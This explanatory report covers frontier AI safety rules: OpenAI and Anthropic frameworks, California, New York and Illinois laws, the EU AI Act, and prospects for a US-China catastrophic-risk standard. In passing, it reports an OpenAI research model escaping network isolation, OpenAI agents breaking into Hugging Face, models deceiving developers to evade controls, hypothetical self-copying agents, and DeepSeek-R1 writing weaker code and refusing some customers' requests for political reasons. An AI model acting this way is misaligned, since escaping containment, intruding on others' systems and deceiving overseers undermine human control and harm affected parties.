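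On 20 September, after Astra's release, an OpenAI research model in training got past its network isolation and reached the internet, and the company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An OpenAI model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

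### Three American states

OpenAI wrote these rules voluntarily, but California has made some company promises enforceable. The main statute, *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

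In the incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber-attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere do not count, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

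California's figures are far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would not reach the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. However, SB 53 is narrower in the kinds of risk it covers. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a power company but directed every step itself, the damage might pass a billion dollars. The risk would still seem to fall outside the law's definition, because the model would not have acted without oversight, escaped anyone's control or helped with a CBRN weapon. OpenAI's cyber threshold would cover the attack if the damage were large enough.

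California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

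Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

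The state requires large developers to follow the frameworks they wrote themselves, but it sets no threshold of its own and does not forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. If a framework contains a promise to halt, as OpenAI's does, breaking that promise is a violation, and the attorney general can sue for up to 1 million dollars. That is a small sum for any company the law covers, although a public lawsuit might hurt more.

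Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. This duty is so narrow that OpenAI could reasonably have argued it did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the break-in did. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

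New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same computing threshold as California's law, and nearly the same duties. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations carry fines of up to 3 million dollars each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it.

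RAISE also contains the provision in American law that looks most like a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years. But the statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and the developer can file it without the model passing a safety test. The New York State Senate's *S10456* (2026), a May bill still in committee, would have the new office set minimum standards for company frameworks, which would bring the scheme much closer to licensing.

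Neither California nor New York requires outside audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the final law omits them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York also dropped them.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and will check whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level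 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models in every state. The laws leave some room for a wider standard. California and New York require developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards, and may accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. An international agreement adopted by Washington could therefore replace part of the state reporting rules without new state laws.

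### What companies and Washington have promised

The state laws let developers weaken their own frameworks. In California, a company that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. The third version, effective from 24 February 2026, no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause and relies mainly on plans for future safety work and published reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

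OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Those conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but under both policies the safeguards a company must maintain can depend on how careful its competitors are.

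The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce the agreement. The audit promise resembles the Illinois requirement, but a company could drop it without breaking a law.

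Trump also issued an executive order in December 2025 to try to stop states from regulating AI, just over a week before New York's governor first signed RAISE, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but an Act of Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law in that case. A foreign government negotiating with Washington would be dealing with an administration that opposes the only binding American rules of this kind.

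### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. These companies must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free, open-source models can skip some of the documentation.

The exemption ends if the model has "systemic risk", and stricter duties then apply. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based partly on how many businesses and people use it. The EU therefore uses a computing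 threshold, as the American states do, and also considers a model's audience, as Chinese rules do.

Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from a model's advanced abilities and has a significant impact on the European market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so the risk of a model wrongly denying millions of people a basic right could qualify even if nobody would be injured, but it would not meet California's definition.

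Companies can show that they are meeting their duties by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This is the same capability-threshold method, with one more risk added.

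Harmful manipulation means deliberately distorting what people believe or do, through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. By signing the Code, OpenAI agreed to assess for Europe much the same danger that it removed from its own framework in 2025. The two documents are consistent, since OpenAI claimed only that persuasion fell short of its own definition of severe harm. Still, American companies and European regulators disagree over which harms count, as do the West and China. Signatories also agreed to look for other systemic risks, including threats to free expression, non-discrimination and democratic processes.

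Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the EU AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

The Act also forbids some uses of AI, including systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions and some forms of social scoring. It classes AI for tasks such as hiring, credit scoring and policing as high-risk, and imposes duties meant partly to prevent discrimination. Most of these duties begin in December 2027 or later. American law also forbids discrimination in hiring, but SB 53 and its counterparts do not treat it as a danger from frontier models. The EU and Chinese lists both cover discrimination and manipulation, but the Act does not make criticism of a government a safety failure.

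Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that mostly make companies assess and disclose their own risks. That fairly describes a developer's routine duties, but the Commission has much stronger powers than California's officials. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it with outside experts, and order a company to restrict it or take it off the market. Since August 2026 it can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

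### Who checks from outside

The rules differ more over outside checks than over the test method.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who must follow it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | State receives reports; no audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | State office reviews incident reports; no audit |
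| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, in stages from January 2027 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | The Commission can evaluate models itself |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary to join | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Reports to the EU AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases |
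| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company policy | OpenAI | Outside testing when OpenAI wants it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | Anthropic | No regulator has to approve it |
| White House accord | No | Six companies that signed | Outside auditor, with no legal enforcement |

Companies have begun to invite more scrutiny than the law demands. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, with procedures for settling disputes and publishing findings. This goes well beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company brings in outside testers only if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable ones are available. Since the pilot is voluntary,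 OpenAI could presumably end it.

The Illinois audits will be harder to escape, but they check compliance with the Act, and much of that means checking whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer that never promised to halt could therefore train a more dangerous model and pass, while a rival that promised to halt at a low threshold could fail for doing so a week late.

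## The case for a shared standard limited to catastrophic risk

Supporters of a catastrophic-only standard think China and the United States can share one without agreeing about political speech, because both have reason to fear the same few disasters. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, compares the situation to the Cold War in CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. He says the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about many things but could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that in the same way, no country wants AI to take over.

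Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues more cautiously in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that talks cannot end the rivalry but can help both sides manage shared risks and build some technical confidence. Xiao sees the two countries starting to agree at least on the importance of AI safety.

Put together, the argument makes four claims:

1. Both governments would lose from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could control.
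2. Both governments now name these dangers in official texts.
3. A standard can cover these dangers and leave speech to national law.
4. The two governments can therefore license developers against a common standard without agreeing on political values.

### Whether both governments would lose

The shared interest is clearest in preventing a pandemic, since a new pathogen would probably reach both countries wherever it started. An AI system that copied itself across the internet would pose much the same problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes dangers that neither side can manage alone as a common reason for rivals to work together.

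A state may even help its rival become safer. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Americans also benefited from fewer Soviet accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

But a shared interest does not always produce prompt cooperation. The CCTV report dates the Moscow–Washington hotline to 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly caused a nuclear war. Neither side had wanted such a war before the crisis either, but they set up the hotline only afterward.

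The shared interest is also weaker for cyber-attacks. States break into each other's networks, so a model that is good at hacking is partly an asset to the government that controls it. Both governments would gain from keeping such a model away from criminals, but it is not obvious that either would gain from promising not to have one.

Finally, leaders have to think a disaster likely enough to justify the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, judged that Chinese leaders were concerned about AI safety but cared more in the short term about innovation and economic growth. Central to the case for a shared standard is the view of Brian Tse of Concordia AI that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks, but he adds in a CNA report that they differ on "how risks are framed and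 prioritised". This is a large exception to their agreement because a licensing standard is mostly a decision about priorities.

### What the official texts have in common

The most systematic evidence of agreement comes from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and the technical papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

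Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and picked out 430 passages, 241 from China and 189 from the United States. They sorted these by risk and by method of governance, then graded the overlap. *Strong* meant that most or all of the material agreed, *moderate* that the two sides agreed in part but with important differences, and *weak* that most of it showed different understandings. Two researchers graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often their separate grades matched, so the grades are informed judgements, and another team might grade some cases differently.

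Agreement was rated "strong" on only two risks, which were unreliable systems and users getting too little information about how systems work. It was rated "moderate" on dangerous capabilities, bias and weak cybersecurity. Agreement was therefore closest on ordinary product quality, which a standard limited to catastrophic risk would leave out.

The grade for dangerous capabilities is an average of very different results.

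| Danger | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Frequent mentions, mainly of biology and chemistry | Fewer mentions, but "quite strong" overlap |
| Cyber-attack | AI that attacks on its own; rivals gaining such abilities | AI that writes malicious software |
| Mass persuasion | Concern in company documents | Little recognition as a model capability |
| Autonomy and self-copying | Widely discussed | Some evidence of concern |

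Even on weapons, the two sides described the problem somewhat differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals in its safety tests under content security, alongside gambling and pornography, though it later renamed the category to refer to bottom lines or red lines. American officials instead asked how much a model would add to what someone could already do with the internet.

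Siddiqui and colleagues also found moderate overlap on licensing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while China had its filing system for public services. Chinese legal scholars had gone further in unofficial drafts of an AI law, proposing registration or licences that could depend on a model's capability or training compute, which is close to the American use of a compute threshold.

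Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities directly, and possibly agree on which ones to test for and where to set critical thresholds. They would limit talks in technical standards bodies to commercial product safety and keep national security out of them. Their findings therefore support negotiating about catastrophic risk, but they would leave this to governments rather than to the committees that normally write international standards.

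Both countries have changed their positions since 2024. Much of the American evidence came from Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded. The Chinese evidence has become stronger. TC260's 2025 and 2026 frameworks cover weapons and loss of control, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping at the 2026 World AI Forum. He called for a global governance framework based on consensus and for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control".

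In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative. But some readers may take the article as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for slowing down.

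Four days after the article appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of their meeting is short and adds little. A supporter of a common standard can cite official Chinese guidance, three American state laws and encouraging remarks by both presidents, but neither national government yet requires its own frontier developers to pass a test for these dangers.

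### Writing a standard that leaves speech out

Chinese experts have already written something close to a narrow standard, which makes it easier to show that writing one is possible. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The laboratory issued its first test report under the framework the same month, and Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests for it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) was that first report, and an expanded version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), followed in February.

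The framework has since reached version 2.0. In November 2026, Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a companion for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same six stages as version 2.0, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the result, reduces the risks and governs the process.

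The thresholds are red lines, which mark outcomes the developer must not accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that the developer should tighten its safeguards. They cover cyber-attack, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

To judge how near a model is to a line, a developer considers what the model can do, where people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could cope. Suppose two models give equally good help with a dangerous experiment. If a company serves one through its own website, it can watch for suspicious users and cut them off. It can't do this with the other if it has published that model's parameters. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower triggers for open-weight models.

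None of this requires a view on socialist core values. Z.AI would presumably need a licence under any common standard, and it has helped write rules that an American safety team could use with few changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most AI developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyber-attack and autonomous behaviour, though their thresholds differ. A few also cover large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

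Persuasion is the awkward item on the Shanghai list because someone would have to decide which persuasion counts as "harmful manipulation", and a government could use that decision to bring political speech back under the standard. The simplest remedy is to leave persuasion out, as OpenAI did when it narrowed its own framework. China could still regulate it under its content rules, and the EU under its code of practice. A standard limited to catastrophic risk would then cover fewer dangers than the Shanghai framework does, but it would be much easier to keep speech out of it.

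Chinese official guidance is harder to divide into catastrophic and other risks. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the same Shanghai laboratory, says TC260's second framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The framework discusses both nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to childbirth.

But people can put two risks on one list and still treat them differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is a good example because Chinese and foreign experts worked on it together. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts risks into five groups, counts information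 integrity among the three most pressing, and says that people still understand too little about what could trigger a catastrophe.

The report recommends a prompt response to harms that spread quickly. If harms may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance, and ensuring that people can take over the system or shut it down. A standard limited to catastrophic risk could adopt this second set of measures and leave the rest to each country. The report shows only that experts from both sides can accept this division, since it does not represent any government's position.

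### Red lines or graded responses

If the two governments leave political values out, they still have to agree on which AI developments could lead to catastrophe. Scientists have mostly tried to define these with red lines. The best-known attempt came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from China and Western countries. Their first statement, in 2023, called for coordinated action. In 2024 they met in Beijing and proposed specific red lines, including one against AI systems that copy themselves autonomously and one against systems that deceive regulators.

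*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes another warning the group issued that year, that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The scientists attributed the danger to misuse and loss of control, much as American state laws do.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a larger campaign that followed in 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of a Nobel prize or the Turing Award. They asked governments for a binding international agreement by the end of 2026. Weeks before that deadline, the United States and China had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but had said nothing precise about red lines.

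In September 2026 Liu Chong proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded responses to them, rather than on fixed red lines. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security.

A graded scheme might be easier to negotiate than a red line because it can distinguish minor incidents from serious ones. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to a second computer inside its developer's laboratory, where staff delete the copy within minutes. Another agent might copy itself to a hospital's computers in the other country, where nobody can remove it. A red line against self-copying would treat the two events alike. Under a graded scheme, the first might call for an internal report and the second for an immediate call between governments. The drawback is that a government could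 protect its own company by arguing that an incident belonged one grade lower, while a breach of a red line is harder to explain away.

Not all Chinese experts share Liu's preference. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, writes in HK01's *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善* that multilateral rules should cap the US-China AI rivalry or draw red lines. Li also suggests that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together, which would fit either approach.

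Shared terms matter whichever approach the governments choose. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants red lines around nuclear weapons, but in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* he also asks for a common definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, countries could use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise urges the official dialogue to find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

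Some of this work has already begun. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, report that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since October 2019. Each side has also published its own three reports on AI terms, so the two have compared vocabularies but have not necessarily adopted a common one.

The new incident channel will show how hard the next step is. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have applied, but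 Chan's might not have. They differ even though both are American analysts discussing a single type of incident, with no political values in dispute.

Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (2025) that countries and companies promote definitions of AI risk that suit their own interests. She thinks it is more useful to treat this contest as a way to learn about an uncertain technology than as a barrier to governance. That is a fair reason to start with provisional definitions and revise them, but a developer facing the loss of its licence would need to know which definition was in force at the time.

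### What rivals can safely work on together

Agreeing on a standard also exposes each side to its rival. Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which joint safety research could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could reveal secrets.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

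Tests for CBRN abilities are among the hardest to run jointly because they can involve secret information about weapons, yet a catastrophic-only standard depends on them most. A government that shared its best questions about pathogens might teach its rival something about them.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification (ways to check that someone has kept a promise about AI) and shared protocols more suitable areas. Their precedent for verification is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams worked together on methods for checking nuclear agreements.

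They also distinguish *collaboration*, where countries do something together, from *coordination*, where they pursue a common goal separately. If each state licensed its own developers against a common text, that would mainly be coordination. American and Chinese officials could each keep their weapons questions secret while following an agreed procedure for running the tests. Each would still want some reason to believe the other's results, which is why verification is so important to this version of the proposal.

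### Whether the experts speak for the state

Most of the evidence for this position comes from professors, think tanks and advisory documents. A sceptic can reasonably object that none of them, including the body that represents China in many of these conversations, can bind a government.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues found that it is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner.

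CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it showed few signs of testing frontier models itself, although some of its members did. It imposed no binding safety requirements on developers, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its leaders could help draft a common standard and explain it to Chinese officials, but they would need the CAC or another regulator to enforce it against a Chinese company.

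TC260's frameworks carry more official weight. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the CAC guided work on the second framework, and two bodies under the CAC released it. Many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing contributed. Carnegie sees the framework as showing how the party-state studies a new technology before deciding how to respond. On that reading, an advisory text is an early stage of policy, and foreign negotiators would be unwise to dismiss it.

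Supporters add that the later stages can come quickly. GB/T 45654 went from a technical document to a final standard in 14 months, and the draft for grading AI applications appeared ten months after the second framework. Work on the mandatory standard for agents has also begun.

This record shows that Chinese regulators can turn guidance into at least a first draft of a standard within months. It is less useful as evidence on catastrophic risk, because the completed standard deals mainly with content and the grading draft covers applications. The order of publication also does not prove that one document led to the next.

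One episode is evidence to the contrary. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version of TC260's safety requirements for generative AI mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The drafters removed the reference from a later version, and the 31 risks in the final national standard do not include this use. They may have thought that the general wording on national security already covered such weapons, or that a content standard was the wrong place to address them.

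## The case that safety cannot be separated from political control

Some observers doubt that a common standard could leave politics to national law, because the Chinese state does not treat AI safety and political control as separate tasks. Alex Colville makes this case carefully in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He was answering Western writers who saw Chinese and foreign ideas of safety converging, including Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

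Singer saw the safety pledge that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024 as evidence that leading developers in both countries agreed on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville points out that ten of the signatories also contributed to the content standard GB/T 45654, which puts violations of socialist core values at the top of its 31 risks. He thinks the companies probably meant the same thing by "safety" in both documents, with the Party's political security first. But a company can help write a content standard and still worry about catastrophic risks such as pathogens, so the overlap is weaker evidence than he suggests.

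Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) named none and described the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, mixed with government-sponsored projects. On another question, Zhipu's model replied that Taiwan had never had a "democratization process". These are only a few answers, but they are what one would expect from companies preparing for the CAC's tests.

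Colville himself supports talks on catastrophic risk. No prominent figure seems to defend the stronger claim that any common standard would bring political control. One can still argue for it from Chinese security doctrine, the powers of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the methods developers use to make models refuse requests.

### One system of security

Xi Jinping introduced the "holistic national security concept" in 2014. Earlier Chinese leaders treated security as something a country needs before it can develop, but according to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, Xi treats security and development as depending on each other. The concept now covers technology, data, food, energy, biology and low-altitude airspace, among other fields. As the concept grows, the Party's Central National Security Commission takes control of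 more areas of policy.

The government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) describes political security as the foundation of national security, the safety of the people as its purpose and the national interest as its guide. Political security means above all the security of the Party's rule and the socialist system. Jude Blanchette, in *Ideological Security as National Security*, contrasts China with the United States and other democracies, which he says do not treat ideology as an integral part of national security.

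Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, reviews the concept's first ten years in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. He counts the 2020 National Security Law in Hong Kong among its achievements, and calls for more technological self-reliance and better ways to counter sanctions. The concept therefore covers both a law used against dissidents and a policy on computer chips.

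On this view, a chatbot that calls for the end of Party rule and a model that helps someone make a pathogen both threaten the same system, and the chatbot threatens its foundation. Even loss of control is a political matter because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also have escaped the Party's control.

### The same regulator

TC260 sits under the CAC, so the agency that decides what Chinese people may read online also has a large say in what counts as an AI risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law but kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the safety framework.

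TC260 mixes the subjects in its other work too. In September 2025 it released a standard on how generative AI services should respond to emergencies, which covers both AI-generated misinformation and cyber-attacks, according to Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025).

If China joined a common licensing scheme, the CAC would be the obvious agency to run it there, since it already runs the filing system. Its officials could then use what they learned from the scheme for censorship as well as safety. For example, if American testers shared a method for spotting dangerous chemistry questions disguised as homework, the CAC could use it to spot disguised questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

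The officials could also use their power over safety licensing to enforce political control. If a company passed its weapons test but its chatbot embarrassed the Party, the CAC could withhold the licence on grounds of "safety". A foreign government would find it hard to tell whether the CAC was concerned about weapons or politics.

### The same tools

A developer usually takes four steps to make a model refuse to discuss a subject. It filters the subject out of the training data, trains the model on examples of requests to turn down, adds a classifier that checks questions and answers, and tests the result with a bank of questions. The method is much the same whether the subject is nerve agents or Taiwan. In its second framework, for instance, TC260 tells developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. A company that already filters its data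 for GB/T 45654 could extend its existing filters to cover this data.

An outside inspector who asked to see these tools would therefore also see the political entries. Colville found sample test questions that sellers had marketed as a supplement to the Chinese standard. A body central to drafting the standard had helped write them. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and public art as a possible form of terrorism. A laboratory might well hesitate to give a foreign inspector its own version of such a list.

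Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports an experiment on the DeepSeek-R1 model by CrowdStrike, an American security company. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks, combined each one with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and sent the model every combination five times. A second model scored the code for security flaws and was 91 per cent accurate on 85 answers that a person also scored.

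DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt did not describe a customer. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. With 250 trials per description, the difference was about 20 programs. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning. The researchers ran the published model without DeepSeek's app, so these refusals must have come from the model's training.

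CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this carried over into its code, but says it lacks the information to be sure. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, went further, writing that the flaws seemed to come from DeepSeek's inherent biases rather than from poor training data. The Tibet figure is also a striking example picked from 121 descriptions, so a repeat of the test might well show a smaller effect.

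### The complaint that a catastrophic-only standard is a Western agenda

The opposite complaint, from the Chinese side, is that a standard limited to catastrophic risks is itself political, because it would cover the dangers that worry the leading AI power and leave out sovereignty, access to technology and development. This argument also has to be pieced together from official texts.

The white paper says China will not accept threats or pressure and will rely on its own strength to solve its security problems. It also says security policy should promote economic development. When the CAC announced the second framework, it said the framework would help share the achievements of AI with the whole world (translation by Geopolitechs). The third framework, which TC260 published in September 2026, classifies export controls that block the AI supply chain as a risk to AI safety.

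Someone who accepts these texts would find a licence that covers only catastrophic risks one-sided. It would test whether a Chinese model could help someone develop pathogens, but would not cover a government that stopped Chinese companies from buying chips. A poorer country might add that it is in more danger of never getting good AI than of losing control of it.

The complaint is right that choosing which harms to count is a political decision, but that does not make the tests themselves political. Whether a model gives a novice a working recipe for a toxin does not depend on who owns the chips. Governments also leave most of their disputes out of most agreements, and China could pursue access to chips in trade talks while its scientists discussed pathogens.

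The white paper also objects to "overstretching the concept of national security", a common Chinese criticism of American trade restrictions. China's own concept has grown to include food and low-altitude airspace, so the United States can make the same criticism of China.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States has also combined political content with technical safety. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first results on 30 September, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

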